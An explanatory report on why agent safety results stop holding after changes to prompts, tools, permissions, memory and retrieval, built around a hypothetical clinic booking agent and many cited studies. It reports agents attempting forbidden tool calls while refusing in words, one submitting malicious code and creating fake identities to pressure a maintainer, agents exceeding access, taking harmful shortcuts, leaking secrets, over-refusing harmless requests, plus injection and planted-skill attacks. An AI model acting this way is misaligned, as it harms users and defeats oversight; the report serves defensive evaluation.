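When an edited prompt makes an agent refuse more harmful requests, the agent may have become better at recognizing them, or it may be refusing more requests of all kinds. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) distinguishes these possibilities using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people decide whether a faint signal is present.

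The method needs the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, *H*, and the share of harmless requests that it refuses, *F*. The function *z* turns each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% about −1. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

Discriminability, *d′*, is higher when the model is better at separating harmful from harmless requests. The criterion, *c*, is lower when the model is more inclined to refuse requests of either kind. Suppose the clinic tries two new sets of instructions, each on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

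| Instructions | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| New version A | 93 | 31 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| New version B | 93 | 16 | 2.5 | −0.2 |

The two new versions would score equally well on a test with only harmful requests, but version A has only made the agent more reluctant. If 100 of the clinic's next 10,000 messages are harmful, version A will stop 9 more of them than the original would, but it will also turn away 1,485 more harmless ones. Staff would probably soon soften the instructions, which would undo the gain.

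Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts covering eight priorities (such as refusing unsafe requests, answering directly or asking for clarification) at three levels of detail, and tested them on 13 models. Most of the prompts behaved like version A. As the instructions became more specific, the average criterion fell from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36, while discriminability hardly changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). By the formulas, this corresponds to refusing about 75% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones with vague instructions, and about 80% and 6% with the most specific instructions. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt put refusal first than when it put answering first. Discriminability depended far more on the model than on the prompt.

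This suggests that a measurement of how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones might survive a prompt edit better than a measurement of how often it refuses, but the evidence is limited. It is strongest for ten open-weight models, which each answered 850 requests. The three leading commercial models each answered only 28 to 30, and the set shared by all 13 models contained just eight harmful requests. A small language model labeled the answers. It agreed with a human rater on 72 of 105 answers, but did better on plain refusals, matching 18 of 21. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested chat replies rather than agents, and an agent's instructions can affect whether it makes forbidden tool calls as well as whether it refuses.

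There is some evidence of the same pattern inside harnesses. Gringras also ran three chains of four calls each that differed only in the wording of the review instructions, so any difference between their results came from the wording. With mild wording, accuracy on the bias questions stayed within 4 points of the direct result in every model. With wording that pressed the models hard to look for bias, accuracy fell in all six, by 2 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. The models had become too cautious, and their share of "cannot be determined" replies rose from 9% to 32% on questions where the passage contained the answer. Similar pressure to look for misconceptions raised scores on the misconception questions, by as much as 19 points for Llama 4.

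Lee and colleagues sent only harmful requests, so their results can't show whether the science harnesses made a model stop recognizing danger or made it more willing to answer every request.

### Why small averages and large failures are compatible

Gringras's harnesses moved the average by less than a point in two cases out of three, while Lee and colleagues saw a rise of 70 points. Much of the difference comes from what they measured. Only 125 of Gringras's 2,617 questions, about 5%, tested whether a model refuses a harmful request. The rest concerned bias, misconceptions, sycophancy and needless refusals, so an agent could become far more willing to help with dangerous chemistry and hardly move the average. Under map-reduce, Llama 4's refusal rate on the unsafe requests did fall, from 94% to 83%.

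The harnesses also had different purposes. Gringras's critic had instructions to look for unsafe, biased or sycophantic answers, while the science harnesses were designed to answer technical questions.

Averages hide changes that cancel out. The critic harness, which looked neutral overall, raised scores on misconceptions by 4 points and on sycophancy by 2, but lowered accuracy from 85% to 68% on bias questions whose passage contained the answer. Averaging also makes the largest increases in Lee and colleagues' results look milder. Across their 20 model-harness pairs, the rate of harmful help on direct requests rose by 9.5 points on average, but the median change was 1 point, and DrugAgent accounted for most of the total.

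The effect of a harness here depends on the model. Statisticians call this an interaction. Other tests also find it, including *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026), which hid malicious instructions in the files and messages of 128 simulated tasks. In a harness called OpenClaw, the attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 54.7% against GLM-5.2, both Chinese models. In another harness, Hermes, the rate rose to 65.4% for DeepSeek and fell to 23.8% for GLM, so which harness was safer depended on the model. The harnesses differ in their tools and permissions as well as their prompts, so the figures show that the interaction exists but not what produces it.

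Using a stronger model may not stop harness changes from affecting safety. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in five coding harnesses and found that the choice of harness affected the safety of stronger models more, while weaker models did badly in all five. GPT-6-Luna was a partial exception, since no harness made it much more harmful on direct requests. However, the adaptive attack's success rate against it still rose from 2% without a harness to as much as 30% with one.

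Even for one model and one harness, a high average refusal rate can hide individual requests for which a small edit changes the outcome. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) took requests that two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, had refused and reworded each one 25 times. The models refused about 95% of the reworded versions, but at least one version got through for 28% of the original requests with GPT-4o and 32% with GPT-4.1. If the clinic retests an edited prompt with only one phrasing of each request, it can miss these failures.

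### Checking the text before the behavior

After changing orchestration code, engineers can easily check whether the model still receives the same text. They can run a set of requests through the old and new code, record every call and compare the two sets. Gringras recommends a similar check of whether safety instructions and other essential parts of a request reach the workers. If a rewrite was meant only to make the code faster and every recorded call is identical, the old behavioral results probably carry over, provided the model's version and settings are the same and the requests exercised every path through the code. A rare path they missed could still drop an instruction.

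If the text differs, the comparison shows what was lost or added but not how the model will react. A missing safety rule is enough to reject the change without further tests. If a rule was reworded, the claims about the agent's behavior remain unresolved, and these studies give no general figure for how far a score might move. The clinic would have to test its own model in its own harness, with harmful and harmless requests, and score the answers as it did the first time.

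## Changes to tools and permissions

Comparing the recorded text of each call shows how a prompt edit changed the model's input. However, it can miss a change to a tool, because the text does not include the tool's code or the software that limits what the tool can access.

### Four ways a tool can change

The entry "updated the agent's tools" in the clinic's change log could refer to any of four changes. An engineer may have added an email tool. An administrator may have let the calendar tool delete bookings as well as read them. A colleague may have rewritten the sentence that tells the model what the calendar tool is for. The supplier may have replaced the tool's code but kept its name and description.

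| Change | What the model receives | Claims it can upset |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | A new description, and later new results | Capability, propensity, permissions and safeguards |
| Wider permission on an old tool | Often nothing new until a call succeeds | Permissions and capability, and safeguards designed for narrower access |
| Reworded description | Different text | Propensity, and safeguards that cover some tools better than others |
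| New code behind an old name | Nothing new until a result comes back | Capability, permissions, and any safeguard inside the tool |

Rewording a tool's description can change how often an agent uses the tool, even if the tool itself works as before. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that some edits to a description made two older models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, use the tool up to ten times as often. Suppose the clinic's agent sends 98% of its messages through a patient portal, where the outgoing filter checks them, and 2% as text messages, which the filter doesn't cover. If a new description calls texting "the quickest way to reach patients", as many as 20% of messages could bypass the filter. An ordinary correction would probably have a much smaller effect. A better description can also invalidate a claim that the agent can't do a task, if it failed in testing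 only because it never picked the right tool.

A change to a tool's code is harder to notice when the tool keeps its name. The model chooses a tool by its description, and nothing ensures that the description matches what the code does. A hash of the tool list also stays the same unless it covers the code. If the tool runs on a supplier's server, the clinic may never see the code.

The clinic also can't count on the agent to spot the problem. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), agents that took in tools from public code repositories consistently struggled to find security flaws hidden in them. Those agents could read the code, which an agent calling a remote tool usually can't. Another agent in the same study wrote a tool for customer data with a fixed list of personal details to look for, then reused it unchanged on medical data without considering what else is private there.

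### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Giving a chat assistant its first tools is the largest change of this kind, because the system can now act as well as write. Most safety tests of language models check whether the model refuses in writing. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether models that refuse in writing also avoid taking the forbidden action.

Six models received simulated tools in six regulated domains: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each domain had seven scenarios that asked for something forbidden, two of them plainly and five with known tricks for getting around refusals, and two that asked for permitted data. Every scenario ran with three versions of the system prompt: a neutral one, one that told the model to verify authorization before calling any tool, and one that told it to call tools proactively.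 With two phrasings of each request, three levels of enforcement and three repetitions, the experiment produced 17,420 usable data points, 13,533 of them from forbidden requests.

For each run *x*, let *F*(*x*) be the set of forbidden tool calls that the model attempted. Cartagena and Teixeira define

$$\text{TC-safe}(x) \iff F(x)=\varnothing, \qquad \text{T-safe}(x) \iff \text{refusal}(x)\wedge\neg\,\text{pii}(x)$$

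$$\text{GAP}(x) \iff \text{T-safe}(x)\wedge\neg\,\text{TC-safe}(x)$$

A run is safe in its tool calls if the model attempted no forbidden calls, including any that a rule would have blocked. It is safe in its text if the final reply contains a refusal and none of the personal details that the researchers planted in the data. The gap consists of runs that are safe in text but not in tool calls. For example, a model might reply that it must follow data protection rules after it has queried the patient records and exported a document.

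| Model | No forbidden call, neutral prompt | With safety instructions | With encouragement to use tools | Range (points) | Gap cases with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 21 | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 57 | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 33 | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 29 | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 39 | 6% |
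| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 45 | 4% |

Even with the safety instructions, every model had some runs in which it made a forbidden call and then refused in writing. There were 219 such runs, about 5% of the runs in that condition. The problem was far worse when GPT-5.2 was encouraged to use its tools. It refused in writing in 266 runs, and in 211 of those (79%) it had also attempted the forbidden action.

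The wording of the system prompt changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points for Claude and 57 for GPT-5.2. An engineer who adds a tool and notices that the agent ignores it may well add a line to the prompt telling the agent to use its tools more, so the team should test the new tool and the new prompt together.

Much of Claude's apparent advantage came from not calling tools. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool call in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models did badly, avoiding forbidden calls in only 11% to 24% of them. DeepSeek's odd result has a similar explanation, because its share of runs without any call rose from 7% to 35% when it was told to use tools proactively. An agent that scores well because it rarely calls tools could become less safe if a reworded tool description leads it to call that tool more often.

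The refusal came in the last message, after the tool calls, so in some gap cases the model may have looked at the data and then decided not to pass it on. Such a run would violate a claim that the agent does not open other patients' records, but not a claim that it does not disclose them. The simulated tools also returned everything without a login, which real systems often require. The detection of refusals is a smaller concern. The researchers used a program that searches for certain phrases, a method that gave misleading results in some of Gringras's data, but here a language model's classifications matched the program's in 97.1% of the cases the model checked.

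### What chat results predict

Cartagena and Teixeira recorded words and actions in the same run, with tools already available, so they did not measure how adding tools affects an earlier chat result. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They gave each of five open-weight models 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, first in a plain chat and then again with tools available.

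Of the requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call. If the clinic's chat-only test had produced 500 refusals out of 500, those rates would mean roughly 50 to 260 unsafe calls. Safety instructions helped some models far more than others. The rate for Gemma 3 fell from 25% with a neutral prompt to 3%, but the rate for Qwen fell only from 63% to 39%. Command R's low figure is weak evidence of safety, because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

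The requests in the tool version named the tools to use, so some of the difference may come from the wording. The models are also small or fairly old, and a current commercial model might do better.

To find a cause, Gupta and colleagues examined the models' internal activity. In each model, they found a pattern that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in chat and is associated with refusing. This refusal signal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were in the context, and in all five a weaker signal was associated with unsafe calls. The weaker signal explains only part of the failure, because restoring it to its chat level eliminated 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, and mostly by stopping the model from calling tools at all.

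Written refusals and actions are related, though. In a small pilot in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), training on written refusals alone lowered the share of harmful requests that led to a tool call by 20 percentage points in one model, 55 in another and 62 in a third. A certificate based on chat refusals is therefore weak evidence about how the same model will behave once it can act, and the relationship varies too much between models for testers to convert a chat refusal rate into a rate of safe actions. The clinic's testers would have to give the agent its tools, repeat the harmful requests and score the calls it attempts.

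### Harmless tools in combination

An agent with one tool that reads files and another that sends messages can leak a file, which neither tool could do alone. A new tool can therefore add more risk than its own function suggests, and a supplier's test of that tool by itself can't show how much. If the agent already has ten tools, an eleventh creates 1,023 new combinations of two or more tools, including ten new pairs.

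Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, estimated how often add-ons that pass a safety check individually become risky together. They found 651 such add-ons in a public registry for coding agents, which form 211,575 pairs. An automatic scanner flagged 22% of the pairs because their combined abilities included a forbidden set, such as reading files and sending data out. After checking 200 flagged combinations by hand, they estimated that only about 18% of the flags were real, which under a further assumption comes to 4% of all pairs. If add-ons were chosen at random, adding one to an agent that already had ten would create a risky pair about 40% of the time.

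A risky pair of add-ons leads to a dangerous action only if the model is willing to carry it out. Wang and colleagues directly asked three Claude models to carry out a dangerous action that certain pairs made possible. Haiku 4.5 made the dangerous calls in all 39 trials, Opus 4.7 stopped partway and Sonnet 4.6 refused. Compliance was highest, at 17 of 18 trials, in a control with no add-ons installed. A new combination therefore affects claims about what the agent can do, while the agent's tendency to do it depends mainly on the model.

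Tools can combine to cause harm even when no one asks for anything dangerous. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that prepares an expense report. It reads a restaurant charge, a calendar entry for lunch, a contact card showing that the guest is a recruiter at a competitor, and a search about non-compete clauses. The assistant then sends the user's manager a report suggesting that the user is looking for another job. Every tool works as intended, and no attacker is involved.

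Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 cases like this, in which two to five tool results together revealed something sensitive that none revealed alone. Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of cases. The researchers designed every case to contain such a conclusion, so the figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary work leads to a leak. Telling the models to be careful helped only slightly.

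### Attempts that a permission used to stop

Widening a permission can have serious results even if the agent's behavior doesn't change. Cartagena and Teixeira tested models with and without software that blocked every forbidden call. The models attempted forbidden calls about equally often in both cases, although the study could have missed a difference smaller than 10 to 13 points. In one run with blocking, Claude recognized a trick in the request and wrote that it should not go along with it. It then tried to read four passwords and keys anyway, reasoning that the access controls would determine whether it could. The controls blocked the attempt, which would have succeeded with a wider permission.

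Before widening a permission, an administrator should look at the log of blocked calls, because it gives a rough forecast of what the agent will do once the block is removed.

In a severe incident in July 2026, AI agents being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, used internet access to act against real people or organizations. This happened in 10 of the 122 runs covered by AISI's *Incident Report*. The agents were attempting a cybersecurity challenge set in a simulated network. The testers had switched off the developers' misuse filters and opened internet access so that the agents could download tools. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

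Without live internet access, the agents could have attacked only the simulated network. The same connection that lets an agent download a program also lets it send messages to strangers. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models became more capable. The incident can't be used to estimate how common such behavior is, partly because errors in some of the task instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules.

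An agent can also have more access than anyone realizes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. To support a claim that an agent is offline, testers should try to connect from inside its environment instead of relying on the prompt.

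### Limits that hold whatever the model does

Some claims can survive this instability, such as the one that the clinic's restricted database account enforces. After investigating the incident, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The same reasoning applies to an agent in use. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing only after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring.

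A limit outside the model supports a safety claim only if every relevant action passes through it. Rewording a tool's description can't create a way around the limit. Changing the tool's code can't either if the database or network enforces the limit, but if the tool's own code did the checking, an update may remove the check. A new tool's route to the data needs its own test. Widening a permission changes the limit itself, so the old claim may be false.

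Partial coverage can reduce leaks without eliminating them. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, with blocking switched on and personal details automatically removed from tool results, the leak rate fell by 6 percentage points for Claude and 31 for GLM. GLM's overall leak rate implies that it still leaked in about a third of those runs, so the improvement wouldn't support a claim that the agent leaks nothing.

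Combinations of tool calls are harder to control because most limits check one call at a time. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) points out that any system that judges each call separately has this weakness, whichever toolkit it uses. A limit can also take earlier calls into account. For example, the clinic could block all outside email for the rest of a session once the agent has opened a patient's file. This rule would hold whatever the model did, but it would also prevent the agent from looking up a patient and then emailing a confirmation.

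*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that limits should also cover what an agent infers from several sources. It lists options including labels that track where data came from, caps on the number of queries, and human approval for risky conclusions, but treats none as settled. The problem is difficult because in each of Qiao and colleagues' cases, including the expense report, the tool results that revealed the secret also contained facts the task required, so blocking any of them would have stopped the work. Unless a person reviews what the agent sends, a claim that it does not disclose such conclusions depends on the model's behavior. The clinic would need to test that claim again whenever a new tool gives the agent another source to combine.

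## Changes to memory and retrieval sources

An agent can gain new information to combine even if its tools stay the same. Suppose the clinic's agent saves a note after each conversation and looks up advice in a folder of leaflets. Six months after certification, it has 3,000 notes, and the practice manager has rewritten a third of the leaflets. The prompt, tools and code are unchanged, and a certificate whose hash leaves out memory still matches. But the model now receives different text, which can change what the agent does.

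An agent's memory grows with use, so two copies that were identical on the first day diverge as their users ask for different things. A retrieval source changes when its owner edits it, and every copy that reads it gets the new text at once. On the open web, the agent's developer doesn't know the owners and isn't told about their edits. A team can keep a list of versions of its own document collection, but tracking memory the same way would require a version for every user and every day.

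### Separating the effect of memory from the passage of time

Counting an agent's unsafe replies month by month can give a misleading picture of how memory affects its safety. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran email agents on the mailbox of an employee at the energy company Enron, using 1,867 messages from January 2000 to August 2001. Unsafe replies accumulated both for the agent with memory and for an agent without it. As the company headed for collapse, the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

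To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers kept the test requests fixed and varied only the agent's memory. They fed an agent the first 200 interactions of a stream, froze a copy of its memory, and gave it 40 ordinary requests, none from an attacker. They repeated this after 400 interactions, 600, and so on. The agent could read the frozen memory but not write to it, so the test requests couldn't change it.

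The same model also answered each request with no memory at all. A violation counted against memory only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the matched reply without memory was safe, and the unsafe content came from something the agent had retrieved from memory. With *U*(*x*, ℓ) equal to 1 when all three conditions hold for request *x* after ℓ interactions, and 0 otherwise, the rate is

$$q(\ell)=\frac{1}{40}\sum_{x}U(x,\ell)$$

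One stream imitated a medical practice, with about 4,000 interactions and many overlapping patients, and another imitated a university registrar's office. The researchers tried eight memory designs. Several that search the whole history reached rates of roughly 30% to 50% as the memory filled. The rate for a design that keeps only recent exchanges stayed flat, often between 10% and 20%. Rates on the Enron mailboxes were lower but also rose. Shuffling the interactions left most of the rise in place, so it came mainly from how much history had accumulated and less from the order of the interactions.

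These percentages don't estimate how often a real office agent would fail. The requests came from a pool that had caused at least one memory design to fail in a pilot. Randomly chosen requests produced lower failure rates but the same upward trend. The language model that judged the replies was also too strict. In an audit of 855 pairs of replies, it attributed a failure to memory 161 times, and a human agreed in 81 of those cases.

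Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that such errors raise the whole curve evenly and so can't create a trend. That is plausible but not certain. They report that the judge wrongly flagged 17% of the safe replies written with memory and 5% of those written without it, so a fuller memory might produce more false alarms as well as more violations.

A further experiment tested OpenClaw and SecLaw, agents that work on a developer's computer and keep their memory in plain text files. The researchers planted unique strings as passwords and keys in the computer's settings files. The agent was allowed to read those files but should never reveal the strings. A program searched for the strings in the agent's replies, the files it wrote and the log of its tool calls, so the experiment needed no judge. The researchers ran each of 20 routine tasks with 0, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated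 notes in memory.

Leaks became more common with longer memory in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw but reached 30% on SecLaw. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the steepest rise and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. No agent pointed out that it was exposing a secret. The individual rates are rough because they come from 20 tasks, but the direction was consistent and doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

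In this experiment, the agent followed one of its own notes, which led to the leak. That note was the same at every memory length, and only the number of harmless notes around it grew. A reviewer who read the added notes one by one would have found nothing to remove.

### How true and harmless notes cause violations

In the office experiments, some violations were leaks, in which one person's details appeared in a reply to another. Others came from outdated facts, such as an address the agent kept using after the sender had corrected it. Summaries caused a subtler problem. In one example, an agent processed two legitimate emails about severance pay, £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another, and stored the range as a summary. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000.

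Designs that search far back and store summaries tended to do worst, though broad recall also accounts for much of memory's usefulness. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarizing can gradually make stored knowledge less accurate. A summary can also keep a fact and lose the limits on its use. At the clinic, "her daughter may collect the prescription this week" could become "her daughter collects her prescriptions". *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* cites AuthMem-Bench, a benchmark that tests for this problem by keeping the stored statement constant and varying whether its source permitted the later use.

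### Lessons and skills an agent writes for itself

Some agents store advice to themselves as well as facts. *Your Agent May Misevolve* tested a coding agent that had worked through ordinary programming tasks for three rounds and drawn strategies from them. When the agent was asked for harmful code with those strategies in its context, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4% and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, with no change to the model's weights. The comparison was with an empty memory, so it doesn't show whether the content of the strategies mattered or whether any coding advice would have had a similar effect.

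The same researchers gave seven leading 2025 models invented work histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the shortcut against the interests of the user or the business. One customer service agent offered refunds that nobody had requested.

The kind of experience an agent stores also affects its safety. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) mixed harmful tasks into the ordinary work of web and household agents. The attack success rate rose steadily as agents stored records of harmful tasks they had carried out. Storing records of refusals kept safety stable but could make the agents less useful.

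The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* distinguishes a memory, which records what happened, from a skill, which prescribes what to do next time. A saved skill therefore deserves the same scrutiny as a new instruction or tool. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), agents went through 25 long episodes in which malicious tasks alternated with related harmless ones. Agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations of agent and learning method, and in 15 of those combinations the harm carried over into a new session.

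Deleting a malicious skill may not be enough, because the agent may already have copied it. The survey describes an attack called EVOMAL, in which an agent imitates a planted skill and saves its own version under a new name. After researchers removed the eight planted skills, an agent built on Qwen3 was still writing skills with the malicious pattern in 68% of tasks by the fifth round. Agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax returned to normal immediately. The clinic could reduce this risk by keeping every new skill inactive until someone has reviewed both the skill and a record of the notes and skills it came from.

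### One certificate for many diverging copies

The divergence between copies also makes other changes harder to assess. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a statistics service that changes its interface on the same day that a new policy bans personal identifiers from reports. A light user's agent might fail one call and recover. A heavy user's agent may have stored templates full of identifiers and a reporting skill written for the old interface, so the same changes could break several tasks and cause a privacy violation.

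The researchers audited 15 public benchmarks and found that none met all their conditions for testing this. Those conditions include applying one change to agents with different histories and measuring its effects on other components. They propose giving each kind of user a separate set of regression tests and reporting the share of previously passed tasks that fail after the change. They have not yet run such a benchmark, and they say its invented user profiles would eventually need checking against real logs from people who consented.

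A random sample of real copies can easily miss a rare problem. Suppose a supplier runs the booking agent for 2,000 clinics, each with its own memory, and 20 of those memories have developed a dangerous combination of notes. If auditors inspect 50 copies at random, they have about a 40% chance of including any of the 20. They would need to inspect about 280 to have a 95% chance. Inspecting the oldest and fullest memories first would probably find problems sooner, but would miss a problem that depends on an unusual user.

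The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that an institute's report on a model is useful because the public receives the same model the institute tested. If the model keeps learning from its users, they soon have a different one. For example, a coding assistant might learn that people who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose, and gradually give in more often.

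The argument concerns updates to a model's weights, and the initiative explicitly distinguishes these from memory and retrieval: "If RAG retrieves harmful information, you can delete the document." (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, adds fetched text to a model's context.) Being able to delete a document makes repair easier, although the copied skills in EVOMAL show that deletion has limits. The distinction matters less for evaluation. The coding agent whose refusals fell by 45 points had frozen weights throughout, but its earlier test result no longer described its behavior.

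The initiative also warns that a learning model may pick up how to pass the tests if evaluators test it continuously. For memory, a simple precaution is to test a frozen copy and discard it afterwards, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did.

### Switching retrieval on

Giving a model access to documents for the first time is a bigger change than editing the documents it already reads. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five small models (four open-weight models and GPT-4o-mini) in three set-ups: alone, as an agent that could search Wikipedia, and as an agent that could search the web. Averaging its results over the five models gives these refusal rates for two sets of harmful requests.

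| Set-up | XSTest requests refused | SafeArena requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 97% | 84% |
| Agent with Wikipedia | 80% | 63% |
| Agent with web search | 78% | 61% |
| Agent with web search and safety instructions | 86% | 70% |

Most of the fall in safety scores came with the move from a bare model to an agent that could search, and fetching one document was enough to produce it. Fetching up to ten documents per search over four rounds made little further difference, and neither did a better search method. Extra safety instructions recovered less than half of the loss. On 250 harmless requests, safety scores for one of the models hardly changed when it could search.

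Yu and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of retrieved text destabilizes safety. Their design can't establish this, because the searching agents also had new instructions to look things up and answer. They mention that these instructions could explain the result. The chemistry tests give that explanation some support, since the attack success rate in two harnesses stayed above the bare model's even with the external tools switched off.

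### Warnings that lead to harmful answers

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, fixed the page in advance, which let them vary its content separately. They matched 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and rated each page from 1 (argues against the harmful act) to 5 (helps with it). Eight open-weight models answered each request with and without a page. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full help), and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack.

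The attack success rate was 28.7% without a page and 47.1% when the model fetched one on the topic. Pages that helped with the requested act raised the average score the most, but pages that warned against it also raised the average, from 1.80 to 2.25, with increases in seven of the eight models. When the request kept the same wording but the pages covered unrelated topics, the average was 1.72, about the same as with no page.

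In one case, a model refused to write a bomb threat, but wrote a detailed one after fetching a page for fire wardens about evacuating a building and reporting incidents. The page contained nothing like a threat, so the content must have come from the model's training. More generally, the warning pages often lacked the harmful details in the answers, and models refused again when the topic's keywords were hidden. The most likely explanation is that a relevant page draws the model's attention to the topic, and the model supplies the details from its training.

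The average score also varied with how the model got the page. It was 2.66 when the model fetched the page in response to the harmful request, 2.47 when the page was already in the prompt, and 2.44 when the model had fetched it one turn earlier for a harmless reason. Testers who paste documents into a chat may therefore underestimate the risk for an agent that fetches them.

The effect of warning pages was much smaller in some commercial models. On the five-point scale, it was between 0.07 and 0.09 for GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model, but 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. These models are all old now, so the study is weak evidence of how a current model would respond.

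### One document with the answer

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) was more tightly controlled than either of these tests. It put 346 harmful questions to five open-weight models in four conditions: with no documents, with unrelated Wikipedia articles, with articles on the topic that lacked the answer, and with a set in which one article contained the answer. It supplied the articles directly, so the quality of a search engine did not affect the results. The table gives the share of harmful questions each model answered correctly.

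| Model | No documents | Unrelated articles | On topic, no answer | One article has the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 26% | 2% | 9% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 0% | 4% | 41% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26% | 1% | 19% | 91% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10% | 3% | 13% | 41% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16% | 2% | 17% | 83% |

The share of answers that automatic judges called unsafe was lower than the share that were correct, because a correct answer isn't always dangerous. But for every model, the unsafe share was also highest when one article contained the answer and lowest when the articles were unrelated. This counts against the view that any retrieved text makes a model less safe.

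On-topic articles without the answer left the rate of unsafe answers near or below its starting level in three models and slightly above it in Phi. Only Qwen became clearly worse. The two studies mostly agree on the models they share, even though this result seems to contradict the finding about warning pages. Nawal and colleagues found that warning pages had a large effect on Qwen2.5-7B and no reliable effect on Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B. Four of their eight models were Qwen models. Warning pages raised the average score of those four by 0.70 points and that of the other four by 0.20. The effect therefore depends heavily on the model, and the average across all eight overstates it for most of the non-Qwen models.

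The low figures for unrelated articles can also make an agent seem safer than it is, because many of those refusals were only statements that the documents didn't contain the information. Suppose the clinic tests its agent with a folder of leaflets about parking and opening hours, and the agent declines every question about overdoses because it finds nothing on the subject. This test shows little about whether the agent would answer if it had the information. If a nurse later adds a detailed toxicology handbook, the main reason for those refusals disappears.

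Together, the three studies cover some changes to a retrieval source much better than others.

| Change | What researchers have measured | What they have not |
|---|---|---|
| Switching retrieval on | Refusals fell by 17 and 21 points on average when five small models could search Wikipedia | How much of the fall came from the agent's new instructions |
| Replacing the collection | Moving from Wikipedia to the web changed average refusals by about 2 points, and those of single models by −13 to +5 | The effect of swapping one company's private collection for another |
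| Adding one document | Correct answers to harmful questions rose from 4–19% with on-topic articles to 41–91% when one article held the answer | How often a search would find that document in a large collection |

Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude that results from safety tests run without retrieval do not carry over to systems with it, and the evidence supports them. When retrieval is switched on, every claim about what the agent refuses should be checked again. A new document collection calls for rerunning the tests on topics it covers that the old one didn't. Adding a single document usually needs no retest, but someone should check whether it answers a question the agent is supposed to decline.

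### Certifying limits and testing with old memories

Recertifying an agent after every new note is impractical. An alternative is to certify limits on what the agent may store or fetch, and to test it with memories as old and full as those limits allow. The survey describes a similar approach to permissions, in which the original grant lists the changes under which it stays valid and sets a fixed limit on what it can authorize.

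As with tools, limits work best when ordinary software enforces them. If the clinic's memory software opens only the notes about the logged-in patient, one patient's notes can't reach another through memory, however many notes there are. Skills and general lessons need a separate rule, because an agent that learns from all patients could carry details from one to another. Software can also delete notes after 90 days, restrict who may edit the leaflets, or require fresh approval for a payment even when there is a note that the patient has already agreed.

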